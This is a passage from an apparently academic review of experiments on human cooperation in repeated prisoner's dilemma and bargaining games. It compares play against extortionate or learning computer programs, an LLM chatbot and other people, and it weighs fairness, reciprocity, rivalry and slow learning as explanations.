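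One change is that defecting no longer costs another person money. A student who thinks she is playing another student may cooperate partly because she wants him to earn something, but she has no such reason with a program. Losing that reason would tend to lower cooperation with both programs, so it can't explain why cooperation with the extortionate one went up.

People may also play differently against a computer because there is nobody to punish. A student who is angry with a greedy partner can reduce his earnings by defecting, though she gives up money herself. If the partner is a program, she gives up the same money and hurts no one. The wish to punish is also a social motive, but it is a response to bad behaviour, and a person can have it without minding unequal earnings as such.

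Holding out for better terms also makes no sense with a program that never changes, so disclosure could raise cooperation among people who care only about money. The instructions without disclosure did describe "a fixed opponent", but many students probably took that to mean the same opponent throughout.

Knowing that the partner is a computer may also change how people learn. Wang and colleagues suggest that the habit of answering defection with defection can keep people from discovering that cooperation would earn them more. This is plausible, because with the extortionate program only the human can end a run of mutual defection. Right after the program defected, students who knew it was a program cooperated more often than students who did not. Even a mild urge to retaliate might therefore have a large effect, because retaliating stops people from finding out what cooperation would earn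 them.

Wang and colleagues crossed disclosure with game length, so they can separate the overall effect of disclosure from that of a longer game. This is enough to reject one simple explanation of the German results, that people just needed more time, because students without disclosure had 500 rounds and moved in the wrong direction. But the design cannot separate inequality from punishment, bargaining or a different style of learning, since disclosure changes all of these at once.

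Game length also combines more than one factor. Students knew roughly how long they would play, and their cooperation in the first 60 rounds of a 500-round game differed from cooperation in a 60-round game, although both groups had the same experience up to that point. Length may have some of its effect because a longer game leaves more rounds in which to profit from an early experiment, which a payoff maximiser would take into account.

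Further versions of the experiment could separate some of these explanations. If a program's earnings went to another student, a refusal would cost that student money, but the player would still have nobody to teach. If a human partner publicly committed to a fixed rule, the player could resent the partner but could not hope for better terms. Wang and colleagues leave open whether playing a computer is the same as playing a person with a fixed strategy.

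They also found some students whose cooperation never improved, even over 500 rounds with disclosure. They could not tell whether these students had failed to see that cooperation paid or had seen it and still refused to cooperate. In an earlier version of the paper, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), Xu, Zhou and colleagues put less weight on money as an explanation. They concluded from the long games with disclosure that participants cared about their earnings "as well as fairness or reciprocity".

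### Unfair offers that nobody chose

Telling people that their partner is a computer changes several things at once, and older bargaining experiments separate some of them. *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995) compared take-it-or-leave-it offers made by another participant, as in the ultimatum game, with offers that a computer drew at random. People accepted unequal offers more often when the computer had drawn them.

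In Blount's experiment, two people shared the money even when a computer set the offer. A responder who accepted a low offer ended up equally far behind the other person either way, but when the computer set it, nobody had decided to treat her badly. Much of the resistance to unfair offers is therefore resistance to the person making them. Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-aversion model does not account for this difference.

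Some people seem to object to inequality itself, even when no one is to blame for it. *Fairness is based on quality not just quantity* reports ultimatum games in which the responder could receive less desirable coins than the proposer. People rejected these offers more often when a human made them than when a computer did, but some rejected the computer's offers too.

Both results concern a single, easily understood decision. When a game has several steps, some of what looks like fairness may come from failing to think ahead. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, studied a three-round bargaining game. *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (1993), an earlier paper by members of the same team, describes the rules. The first player offers the second a share of $5.00. If the second player refuses, the sum shrinks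 to $2.50 and he makes an offer. If the first player refuses that, the sum shrinks to $1.25 and she makes the last offer.

Suppose both players care only about money. In the last round the first player can keep almost all of the $1.25, because the second player will take anything over nothing. So in the second round the second player has to offer her $1.25, which leaves him with $1.25. In the first round, therefore, she only needs to offer him $1.25, and she can keep $3.75.

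People offered other people $2.11 on average, much nearer to an equal split. They offered robot players $1.84 when they knew the robots would follow the selfish reasoning just described. After the experimenters taught people backward induction, their average offer to the robots was $1.22.

The average offer to a person was $0.86 above the selfish prediction. Replacing the person with a robot removed a little under a third of this excess ($0.27), and the teaching removed the rest. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most of the excess came from limited calculation and some from fairness. They also recorded which amounts people looked at on a computer display, and found that untrained players did not look at the later rounds in the order or for the time that the reasoning requires.

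Even the $0.27 doesn't measure fairness alone. A selfish player also has a reason to offer a person more than $1.25, because the person might angrily refuse a low offer. She has no such reason with a robot that she knows will accept. As in the prisoner's dilemma experiment, replacing the person with a machine changed both the player's expectations and her feelings.

In both cases, knowing that the partner was a computer moved people only part of the way towards the most profitable choice. To get the rest of the way, people in the bargaining game needed a lesson, and those facing the extortionate program needed a longer game.

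### Changing the label without changing the partner

If an experiment tells people truthfully whether they are playing a human or a computer, the partner's behaviour may differ along with its description. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. Their 698 participants played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma online, some with a human and others with a program. In each group, about half were told the truth about their partner and the rest were told the opposite.

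The program, called S++, learns during the game. It rewards cooperation, sometimes forgives a lapse, and punishes a partner who keeps defecting. People cooperated slightly more with it (46%) than with other people (41%), because cooperation between humans faded over the game while cooperation with the program held steady. But whether the partner was a person or the program, people cooperated less when they thought it was a program. When people knew they were playing the program, they cooperated with it about ten percentage points less, which erased its advantage over a human partner.

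Disclosure had the opposite effect with the extortionate program. The two results are compatible if knowing that the partner is a machine weakens social motives in general. People would then feel less goodwill toward an ordinary partner and cooperate less, but feel less resentment toward an extortionate one and cooperate more.

The label seems to have affected how people responded to their partner's moves more than how they began. In the first round, the difference in cooperation between the groups was small and could have been due to chance. It became significant in the second and third rounds, both after the partner had cooperated and after it had defected. This timing does not fully fit the idea that people simply felt less goodwill towards a program, since they should then have cooperated less from the first round. Later in the game, a small initial difference could also have grown because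 S++ expects less from a partner who defects a lot, and then makes less effort to establish mutual cooperation.

Higher earnings do not explain why people defected on the program. Those who cooperated more also tended to earn more, both with humans (a correlation of 0.52) and with programs (0.58). These correlations don't show that cooperating raised earnings, since a player with a cooperative partner will find it easier both to cooperate and to earn money. But when the researchers told another 190 participants that people are better off if they treat the program as if it were human, it made essentially no difference.

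Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, separated the effect of a partner's behaviour from the effect of knowing that the partner is a computer, without deceiving anyone. They recruited 1,847 people online to play ten repeated prisoner's dilemmas each. One group played other people. A second group played a program that imitated people. At the start of each game it picked a participant from the first group, and in each round it chose as that participant had chosen in a similar situation. The third group played a program that had learned to earn as much as it could against the imitator. Participants knew which of the three they faced.

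The researchers also varied δ, the chance of another round. With their payoffs (120, 90, 40 and 0), cooperation can be profitable for selfish players when δ is above 0.375, but a player who worries that her partner may defect needs it to be above about 0.58. The table gives the share of games that people opened with cooperation, leaving out the first three games as practice:

| Chance of another round | Human partner | Imitating program | Profit-maximising program |
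|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 77% | 65% | 57% |

The important comparison is between the first two columns. The researchers made the imitating program behave as much like a person as they could, but people still opened with cooperation 12 to 23 percentage points less often with it than with a human partner. In the first game, over half of the participants opened with cooperation whatever their partner was. The gap grew as they played more games, so here too people took time to adjust to a machine.

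In the third column the partner's behaviour changed as well. The profit-maximising program never opened with cooperation at the two lower values of δ, and people learned to defect against it. At δ = 0.85 it always opened with cooperation, but people did so only 57% of the time. They still averaged 87 a round, close to the 90 that mutual cooperation yields and well above the 70 that people earned with each other, while the program averaged 56. Few of these participants seem to have minded being so far ahead of a program, although an inequity-averse person would feel bad about having that large a lead over another person.

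The researchers kept whatever the programs earned. The instructions did not mention this, and Blonski and colleagues note that people in such experiments usually assume that nobody receives a machine's money. So even with this careful design, we cannot tell whether people cooperated less because the partner was a machine or because no person would benefit. The experiment does show that the label itself has an effect when the partner's behaviour stays nearly the same.

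### Do people maximise once the partner is a machine?

If disclosure removed the social motives and nothing else stood in the way, people who knew that they were playing a program should earn as much as they can. They do seem to move in that direction. In Blonski and colleagues' experiment, opening cooperation rose by 29 points with a human partner when δ passed the 0.58 threshold, by 37 points with the imitating program and by 48 points with the profit-maximising one. (The difference between 29 and 37 could be due to chance.)

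The experiment by Duffy and colleagues is the cleanest test of how well people maximise their payoff, because participants had nothing to discover about their partner. They knew it was a program playing Grim, and they had to pass a quiz on this before starting. In every round, the screen also showed what the program was about to do. Participants only had to compare the immediate gain from defecting with the later loss.

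People who knew they were playing a program responded strongly to this trade-off, and followed the selfish incentive much more closely than people playing each other. The students' opening cooperation rose from 9.5% to 76% when δ rose from 0.1 to 0.7. From earlier experiments between people, Duffy and colleagues estimate that the same change would raise cooperation only from about 46% to 56% among inexperienced players, and from 16% to 63% among players with 25 games of experience.

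But very few people followed the theory completely. In theory, players should cooperate in every round when δ is above 0.5 and defect in every round when it is below. Only 2% of the students did exactly that, along with 1% of a group of 149 online workers and 3% of another group of students who faced higher values of δ. This standard is strict, since one mistake in 48 choices is enough to fail it. But the theory also does poorly by a looser standard, since about 90% of people in the first two groups made at least seven mistakes.

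Some of the mistakes cost participants little money. When δ was 0.4, over half of the opening choices were cooperative, although defection pays more. With this experiment's payoffs (120, 75, 30 and 15), always defecting earns 140 points on average at that δ, compared with 131 for cooperating first and then defecting, and 125 for always cooperating. Each point was worth a cent, so a participant who chose wrongly lost between 9 and 15 cents, and only if the experimenters drew that game for payment.

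Cheapness doesn't explain the other errors as well. The mistake of cooperating again after defecting was about as common among the online workers (54%) as among the first group of students, and 40% of the third group made it too, although the screen showed them that the program would defect. Others cooperated at first, then defected in a round they seem to have guessed would be the last. They had no basis for the guess, since the chance of another round never changed, but people did this more as they gained experience. If both players were human, an observer would probably take the same move for a betrayal or a response to suspected betrayal.

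Duffy and colleagues explain the pattern by inattention. In their model, a person starts with a rough idea of how well cooperation usually pays in life outside the laboratory. Call this her default, d. She then thinks about the game and arrives at a noisy impression of how well it pays here, s. Her final estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = λ × s + (1 − λ) × d

A player cooperates if the estimate is above zero. If she understands the problem well, the weight λ is close to 1 and she makes few mistakes. λ is low for someone who finds the problem confusing, and she mostly does what works in other situations. One prediction is that personal traits unrelated to the game should affect only people who understand it poorly. The results roughly fit this prediction, as more patient people opened with cooperation more often, but only among those who scored low on a test of cognitive reflection.

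Duffy and colleagues' participants cooperated too much when cooperation didn't pay, though they had little reason to be kind to a program. They also defected when cooperation did pay, though the program had given them no reason to retaliate. If people make these errors when they know the program's rule, we should expect more of them in the extortion experiments, where the program chose partly at random and its rule wasn't explained. The quarter of choices that were still defections at the end of Wang and colleagues' long games therefore need not reflect any remaining concern for fairness.

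People can know that their partner is a machine without knowing what it will do. *Playing Against the Machine* shows how much it matters whether they know what it will do. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 students at two British universities play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas each, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Most of the students knowingly played GPT-5.2, a chatbot built on a large language model. Some could not talk to it, some could chat with it before each game, and some before every round. A fourth group played other students and could chat before every round.

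Students cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with a single chat before each game, and 85% with a chat before every round. In every version, the chatbot cooperated in the first round at least about 90% of the time and mostly behaved like tit for tat, so the difference came from the students.

Students who could not talk to the chatbot earned less than they could have. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of them followed a strategy of always defecting. With payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, always defecting against tit for tat earns an average of 105 points per game, while always cooperating earns 150. These are worth £8.40 and £12.00 if the experimenters pay for that game. Since a payoff maximiser would cooperate with this partner, selfishness alone does not easily explain the low cooperation. More likely, students didn't know that the chatbot would return their cooperation, and those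 who could chat found out in a short conversation. Those who couldn't chat were also finding out as they played, since both sides cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three.

When students could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the chatbot than with another student, a difference of borderline statistical significance. So the reluctance to cooperate with machines that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found does not always appear. We can't tell whether students were reluctant in the games without chat, because no group played other students without chat.

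The comparisons that Anwar and Georgalos do make are also weaker because the students came from two universities. Those who chatted with the chatbot were at Lancaster, while those who played it without chat and those who played each other were at Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos expect this not to matter, since the undergraduates are similar and the instructions were the same. The difference in universities probably can't explain a rise from 49% to 84%, but it could explain a difference of 8 points.

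The students also seem to have used different strategies with the two kinds of partner. When they played each other with chat, an estimated 40% followed tit for tat and 15% cooperated unconditionally. When they played the chatbot with the same kind of chat, an estimated 40% cooperated unconditionally and none followed tit for tat. These estimates are uncertain because the two strategies differ only after someone defects, which rarely happened. But they fit the idea that people see less point in reciprocating a machine's behaviour.

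## Is it fairness, or reciprocity, rivalry or slow learning?

People may refuse to cooperate with an extortionate partner because they want a fairer split, are copying their partner's last move, want to beat their partner, or haven't discovered that cooperation pays. All four explanations predict low cooperation with an extortioner, but they predict different behaviour when the partner is generous, the game is longer, or people know the partner is a machine.

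### What it takes to discover that cooperation pays

Suppose a selfish player and the strong extortionate program have both been defecting. To find out what cooperation earns, she has to cooperate alone and get 0 instead of 1. If she cooperates in the next two rounds as well, she has a 46% chance of getting 0 again in the second round and a 21% chance of getting 0 in all three. On average, she earns about 3.5 over the three rounds, compared with 3 if she had kept defecting, but that small advantage is hard to notice when her payoffs vary so much.

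A player gives up no less by trying cooperation with the strong generous program. It sometimes cooperates unprompted, so someone who keeps defecting earns about 2.2 a round. Here too, a player who switches to cooperation needs three rounds, on average, to come out ahead. But the evidence is clearer with the generous program, because it returns her cooperation every time.

Xu and colleagues worked out what a player can expect to earn in the next round, depending on what happened in the last one:

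| Last round | Extortionate: cooperate now | Extortionate: defect now | Generous: cooperate now | Generous: defect now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2.08 | 3.77 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Only the player cooperated | 1.61 | 3.15 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Only the program cooperated | 0 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.73 |
| Both defected | 0 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 2.46 |

In every row, defecting earns more in the round itself. She can see the reason to cooperate only by comparing rows. With either program, the worst she can expect after cooperating is better than the best she can expect after defecting (1.61 versus 1 with the extortionate program, 3 versus 2.46 with the generous one). Someone who only considers which choice just earned more will learn to defect against both programs.

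McAvoy and colleagues predicted that selfish learners would come to cooperate with both programs. Their simulated learner compares the average payoff of its current strategy over a long game with that of a slightly different one, and switches if the new one does better. Unlike a real person, it never has to play a losing round to find out which is better. So people who don't behave like this learner may still be selfish.

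Learning is also slow, even in good conditions. In Xu and colleagues' 500-round games with disclosure, cooperation kept rising for about half of the game with both programs, while the students in Kiel and Hamburg had only 60 rounds.

If people refuse because they can't tell what cooperation earns, better information should make them more willing to accept unequal terms. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, report something like this in a different game. One player, the truster, earns most by cooperating if her partner is likely enough to cooperate too. The partner is tempted to defect, and he can extort her by cooperating just often enough to keep her cooperating. Trusters met a new, randomly chosen partner each round. Some saw only what he had done in his previous round, while others saw how often he had cooperated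 so far.

Among trusters who saw how often their partner had cooperated, all those whose strategy the researchers could identify were willing to cooperate with a partner who sometimes defected. Most commonly, they required him to have cooperated at least half the time. About a fifth accepted cooperation in one round in four, a rate at which cooperating no longer earned them anything extra. When players chose round by round, 10 of the 29 partners in this version earned more than mutual cooperation would have given them, compared with none of the 27 partners whose trusters saw only the last move.

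This is hard to reconcile with the fairness explanation, since trusters who saw the frequency could also see more clearly that they were getting a bad deal. D'Arcangelo and colleagues conclude that fairness matters much less here than in the ultimatum game. But the two players had different roles from the start, and people may find it easier to accept earning less than someone else when that person is in a better position than when they are equals.

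In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, cooperation with the extortionate program fell during the 500-round games in which students were not told about the program. This is the strongest evidence against slow learning, because slow learners should have come to cooperate at least somewhat more, as the students who knew about the program did.

Slow learning can explain why a refusal to cooperate lasts, and it may be why the students who weren't told about the program got stuck in mutual defection. But it doesn't explain why students who knew about the program escaped it. To explain why disclosure matters, we also have to consider people's beliefs or feelings about their partner.

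### Copying the partner's last move

A player who follows a fixed rule based on Hilbe and colleagues' two percentages, cooperating 81.1% of the time after the partner cooperated and 22.0% after it defected, would cooperate about as much as they observed with the strong programs. They did not make this calculation, but it can be done from their figures.

Take the strong extortionate program, and let m be the share of rounds in which both cooperate and s the share in which only the human does. If both have just cooperated, they both do so again with probability 0.692 × 0.811 = 0.561. If only the human has just cooperated, both cooperate next with probability 0.538 × 0.220 = 0.118. There is no other way to reach mutual cooperation, so in the long run

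m = 0.561m + 0.118s

which gives m = 0.27s. The human cooperates in m + s = 1.27s of all rounds. The program cooperates in 0.692m + 0.538s = 0.725s of them. By the fixed rule, the human's cooperation must also equal 0.220 plus 0.591 times the program's, where 0.591 is the difference between the two percentages. So

1.27s = 0.220 + 0.591 × 0.725s

and s is about 0.26. The human therefore cooperates in about 33% of rounds. The same method works for the other programs:

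| Program | Cooperation under the fixed rule | Observed cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortionate | 33% | 29.6% |
| Mild extortionate | 42% | 39.5% |
| Mild generous | 60% | 64.8% |
| Strong generous | 65% | 70.3% |

The rule ranks the four programs correctly and comes within about five points of each. With the strong programs, it produces a gap of 32 points, about three-quarters of the actual gap.

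A small bias in the program has a large effect because each defection tends to lead to another. The extortionate program sometimes defects after the human cooperates, the human usually defects in reply, and the program always answers that with another defection. Under the fixed rule, both players would defect in 55% of rounds with the strong extortionate program and in 8% with the strong generous one.

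The calculation is partly circular, though, because the two percentages come from the same 60 people whose behaviour it is meant to explain. Suppose people didn't copy the programs' moves, but cooperated steadily with generous programs and refused to cooperate with extortionate ones because they cared about fairness. Generous programs cooperate more often, so most of the rounds that followed a program's cooperation would involve people who were cooperating anyway. The pooled figures would then make it look as if people were copying.

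Comparing the rates for each program separately gives a better test, since people with a fixed habit should have the same rates whichever program they face. In Xu and colleagues' long games with disclosure they did not:

| Program | Cooperation after the program cooperated | Cooperation after the program defected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortionate | 78% | 61% |
| Strong generous | 66% | 41% |

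People were still more likely to cooperate after cooperation, but with the extortionate program they also cooperated most of the time after a defection, well above the 22% in Germany. Raising only that rate from 22% to 61% in the fixed rule increases long-run cooperation with the strong extortionate program from 33% to 69%. The students with disclosure cooperated in 68.4% of rounds. So disclosure may have worked mainly by making people less inclined to answer defection with defection.

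A fixed rule cannot explain why that inclination changed. It also cannot explain why cooperation with the generous programs in Germany rose steadily, because people who followed the rule would settle near their long-run rate within about ten rounds.

People also copy their partners less when doing so could lose them their place in the game. In Hilbe and colleagues' experiment on unequal power, some players could replace partners who displeased them. Those who extorted cooperated in 37.1% of rounds. Their partners cooperated in 59.2%, well above the 44% or so expected under the fixed rule from the earlier experiment. The rule fits well in groups without an extortioner, where it gives 53% and both sides cooperated in 51.9% of rounds.

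People therefore probably copy their partner's moves partly because of what they think of the partner, which is closer to reciprocity than to habit. Reciprocity also requires participants to notice less than inequity aversion does. Hilbe and colleagues point out that no single move identifies an extortioner, and that the unfairness only appears over many rounds. But a student who cooperates and gets nothing notices that immediately.

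Some copying may just be a sensible response to having little information. In D'Arcangelo and colleagues' experiment, trusters who saw only their partner's last move mostly played tit for tat, while those who saw the partner's overall record tolerated some defection.

### Wanting to come out ahead

A player who wants to beat her partner can't do so against an extortionate program. The best she can do is defect in every round and tie, with a payoff of 1 each. A player who dislikes inequality strongly enough will also defect in every round, so defecting doesn't show which motive a player has.

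The generous program is more informative about rivalry. When a player defects against the strong version, her lead grows by two units for each unit of money she gives up, so she should defect if a unit of lead is worth more than half a unit of money to her. In Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, only one of the 30 people facing a generous program never cooperated in the last ten rounds, so strong rivalry must have been rare among these students.

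A person can dislike being behind without minding being ahead (in Fehr and Schmidt's model, a positive α and a β of zero). The experiments with extortionate and generous programs cannot distinguish this person from someone who dislikes both, because the two have the same reason to refuse extortion and neither has a reason to defect against a generous program. Refusing to be extorted is therefore no evidence that a person would refuse to extort someone else.

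*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) reports in full the bonus experiment that Milinski's review describes. In it, 102 students at the University of Kiel played 49 rounds in pairs, with the same payoffs as in the experiment with programs. In 15 pairs there was no prize for finishing ahead. In 18 pairs, one player, known to both, would receive €10 if she earned at least 10% more than her partner. In the other 18 pairs, either player could win the €10 this way.

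| | No bonus | Bonus for one player | Bonus for either player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds in which both defected | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Earnings per round, without the bonus | €0.231 | €0.189 | €0.190 |

In the 18 pairs where only one player could win the bonus, ten of the eligible players finished at least 10% ahead, compared with two of their partners. The bonus also made extortion worthwhile. Extortionate players earned less from the game itself than generous players did in pairs without a bonus, because their partners often defected. With the €10 included, the extortionate players earned much more than the generous ones.

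This shows that people will compete for money, which is different from enjoying winning. A payoff maximiser would also try to win the bonus, because spread over 49 rounds it was worth about €0.20 a round, more than the average player in those pairs earned from the game.

The pairs without a bonus are better evidence on rivalry as a motive, because finishing ahead brought them no prize. They cooperated the most, and Becks and Milinski found nine generous players among them and no sign of extortion.

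The partners who had no chance of winning the bonus cooperated in only 38% of rounds, although those who faced an extortioner would have earned more by cooperating fully. Becks and Milinski point to people's aversion to being behind, and to attempts to make the extortioner behave better. Those attempts failed, but partners could not have known in advance that they would. Some partners may also have wanted to stop the other player from getting the bonus, which they could do by keeping her lead below 10%.

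Afterwards, the students rated how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Partners gave extortionate players an average of 5.1 when only the extortionate player could win the bonus, and 3.5, which is close to neutral, when either player could win it. This suggests that people resent an opponent less for coming out ahead when both had the same chance, which a model based only on final payoffs would not capture. But each average comes from only about ten people, and the extortion was milder when both could win.

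Earning less than a partner can also be mistaken for playing badly. Pulcu (2024), in *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness*, concludes that people fail to escape extortion by "individualistic" opponents and risk extinction in 70% of cases. Pulcu reanalysed an ultimatum-game experiment in which 50 people made 120 offers to each of two computer responders, choosing between two possible offers in each round. One responder put more weight on its own share, and the other on equality. The experiment did not put anyone's survival at stake or remove anyone from the game.

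Pulcu treated this as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which the person cooperates by choosing the offer more likely to be accepted and the computer cooperates by accepting it. He then projected how each pair would play in the long run. "Extinction", meaning a higher projected payoff for the computer than for the person, happened in 70% of pairings with the individualistic responder and 14% with the prosocial one, but the average projected payoffs of people and computers did not differ significantly. The projection also treats rejected offers as losses, when both sides simply got nothing.

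The language of survival therefore adds no evidence about motives. In those terms, finishing behind the opponent is a failure, which is how a rival would see it. But a person who raises her offer because the responder would otherwise refuse may earn less than the responder and still be earning as much as she can. Pulcu also looked for true zero-determinant strategies in the 100 pairings and found none, so the experiment does not directly test how people respond to them.

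### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Experimenters could pay the strong extortionate program's earnings to another student, and tell everyone so, to change the split without changing any of the program's moves. If the player gains g over the mutual-defection payoff, the other student then finishes 2g ahead of the player.

In a second version, the experimenters pay the other student 1 plus only a third of the program's gain. The player's program and possible earnings are unchanged, but in the long run the two students now earn the same amount. Someone who dislikes inequality, or only dislikes being behind, should cooperate more in this version. People who copy out of habit or haven't learned that cooperation pays should behave as before.

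A third version could separate the two kinds of dislike. Here the other student's average payment is 1 − g, so he loses whatever the player gains by cooperating and she ends up 2g ahead. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, her satisfaction is

U = 1 + g − 2βg = 1 + g(1 − 2β)

If β is zero, she should cooperate fully. If it is above 1/2, she should defect. (A player who simply cares about the other student's welfare might defect too, so a refusal here would need some follow-up.)

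Two more changes would deal with reciprocity and slow learning. In half of the games the other student would choose the program from a list, and in the rest the experimenters would pick it at random. Half of the players would also see a table of what always cooperating and always defecting earn on average. Each explanation then predicts a different result:

| If people refuse because of | Equal split, same moves | Program picked at random | Table of average earnings |
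|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of inequality or of being behind | More cooperation | No change | No change |
| Reciprocity towards the other student | Little change | More cooperation | No change |
| Slow learning | No change | No change | More cooperation |
| Habitual copying | No change | No change | No change |

Real people probably have a mixture of these motives, so the size of each change would matter more than whether it occurred. The German groups of 14 to 16 would be too small to measure these sizes. In Xu and colleagues' long games, the standard deviation of people's cooperation rates was 20 percentage points with the extortionate program and 35 with the generous one. If it were 30 here, each group in a comparison would need about 63 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 15 points. The games would also have to last several hundred rounds, since students who knew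 they were playing a program took about 250 rounds to finish learning.

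## Do fair-minded people cooperate more with another human?

If people refuse extortion because they care about fairness, those who care most about it should also behave differently from others in other games. Researchers test this by measuring people's fairness preferences in one task and checking whether these preferences predict their behaviour in another. When both players are human and cooperation is profitable, the measured preferences usually predict little. This is the main evidence against fairness as an explanation of behaviour in repeated games.

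### From one game to the next

Blanco and colleagues measured both parameters of Fehr and Schmidt's model, α (how much a person minds being behind) and β (how much she minds being ahead). For α, they used an ultimatum game over £20 and asked each participant which offers she would accept. Someone who would take £6 but not £5 is presumably indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer of about £5.50. Accepting that offer would leave her £9 behind the proposer, while rejecting it would give both players nothing, so 5.5 − 9α = 0 and her α is about 0.61.

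To estimate β, they asked each participant to choose between keeping £20 while another person got nothing and an equal split, which ranged from nothing to £20 each. A participant who first chooses the equal split at £11 each is indifferent at about £10.50 each. Keeping the £20 is worth 20 − 20β to her, and setting this equal to 10.50 gives a β of about 0.48.

Eleven of the 72 participants gave answers that did not yield a clear value, which left 61. Their α and β were unrelated (a correlation of −0.03). Twenty-three of the 61 minded being ahead more than being behind, which Fehr and Schmidt had assumed nobody does.

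The model then predicts that anyone with β below 0.3 will contribute nothing in the two-player public-goods game. This was close in total, since 20 people had a β that low and 17 people contributed nothing, but only 7 people were in both groups. The other 13 people with a low β contributed something, and 10 of the remaining 41 people contributed nothing.

The measurements predicted individual choices better in a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player knew what the first had done before choosing. If the first player cooperated, cooperating in return gave both players £14, while defecting gave the second player £17 and the first £7. Defecting was therefore worth 17 − 10β to the second player, which is less than 14 if β is above 0.3. Among people with β below 0.3, 80% defected on a cooperator, compared with 54% of the rest, a difference of borderline statistical significance. For the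 group as a whole, the model predicted badly in this game, expecting 20 people to defect when 38 did.

A second mover sees what her partner did before she chooses, but a player in the public-goods game has to guess what her partner will do. A fair-minded player who expects her partner to contribute nothing will also contribute nothing, so differences in expectations may hide differences in fairness.

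Blanco and colleagues favour another explanation, that different games bring out different motives and that someone with one of these motives often lacks the others. People who returned cooperation as second movers also tended to contribute more in the public-goods game (correlation 0.41), but β hardly predicted contributions (0.13). In the task that measured β, the other person had done nothing for participants to reciprocate.

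### Generous people in a repeated game

The participants in that experiment played each game only once. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, looked for the same kind of link in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 278 people, mostly students in the Boston area. In each round a player could pay 2 units to give her partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the version of the game. There was a 7/8 chance of another round. The computer reversed one choice in eight at random, and players could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

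Cooperation can be part of a Nash equilibrium with the larger benefits, but not with a benefit of 3. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could earn more by changing only her own strategy. After the repeated games, most participants divided $6 between themselves and a stranger who would otherwise get nothing. Of these, 45% gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

When the benefit was 3, people who gave money to the stranger cooperated an estimated 16 percentage points more often than those who did not. With the larger benefits, the estimated gap was only 4 points and could easily have been due to chance. When cooperation could pay, people who gave nothing were, if anything, less likely to always defect. The difference in the gap between versions was statistically significant only when Dreber and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as age and gender, so it is less certain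 than it may appear.

They also asked which strategy an inequity-averse player with α = 2 and β = 0.6 would choose if she knew how everyone else played. With a benefit of 3 she would always defect, as a payoff maximiser would. Inequity aversion therefore doesn't explain why some people cooperated there. The table shows four of the strategies when the benefit was 8, with earnings and satisfaction in units per game:

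| Strategy | Estimated share of players | Earnings | Satisfaction of the inequity-averse player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for two tats (defect only after two defections in a row) | 20% | 29.7 | 15.0 |
| Tit for tat | 7% | 29.0 | 19.9 |
| Suspicious tit for tat (defect first, then copy) | 0% | 28.8 | 20.9 |
| Always defect | 23% | 21.0 | 9.8 |

The inequity-averse player would choose suspicious tit for tat, which nobody seems to have played. Many people played tit for two tats, which earns a lot with cooperative partners but falls behind those who defect. A payoff maximiser accepts those losses because she gains more with cooperative partners, but someone with a high α minds them much more.

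Neither motive explains the 23% who always defected. They earned much less than they could have, and they also did badly by the standard of an inequity-averse player. Dreber and colleagues suspect incomplete learning, since a person who never cooperates doesn't find out how her partners would have responded.

Simple altruism accounts fairly well for what people did when the benefit was 3, if players value a unit for their partner at 0.22 of a unit for themselves. But at the same value, it predicts much more unconditional cooperation than people showed when the benefit was 8.

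These results are strong evidence that generosity isn't what makes people cooperate when cooperation pays. They are less informative about reciprocity, because a gift to a stranger measures how much someone wants to help, which may have little to do with how she responds to unfair treatment. Dreber and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such motives.

Gill and Rosokha (2020), in *Beliefs, learning, and personality in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, report that the survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette also found no robust link between personal characteristics and cooperation where selfish players can sustain it, though the survey described the evidence as sparse.

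Gill and Rosokha's own experiment did find a link with trust. They had 394 students fill in a personality questionnaire and then play 25 repeated games. More trusting students cooperated more overall, but not in the first game. They responded more strongly to cooperative partners, while less trusting students responded more strongly to uncooperative ones. By the last game, the trusting students also expected more cooperation from others. Trust therefore seems to have affected cooperation by changing what people expected to earn from it, which a payoff maximiser also cares about.

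### Cooperating when there is no next round

Cooperation usually drops when people know that a game is about to end, but the drop is hard to interpret. A selfish player stops cooperating because she has no future earnings to protect, and a fair-minded player may also stop because she expects her partner to.

Reuben and Suetens removed this ambiguity by having one player in each pair state how she would respond to cooperation and to defection. Players made separate choices for the last round and for earlier rounds. If a player would return cooperation only when the game continued, she was protecting her reputation. If she would return it even in the last round, she had some other motive, because her partner's cooperation was certain and no future play depended on her response. Reuben and Suetens used this distinction to conclude that cooperation in repeated games is mostly strategic.

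Fairness can still matter, however. Reuben and Suetens chose the payoffs and the chance of another round so that two players who knew each other to be selfish could not sustain cooperation. A selfish player had reason to cooperate only if she thought her partner might return cooperation even in the last round. A few fair-minded people, or just a belief that they exist, can therefore lead many selfish people to cooperate.

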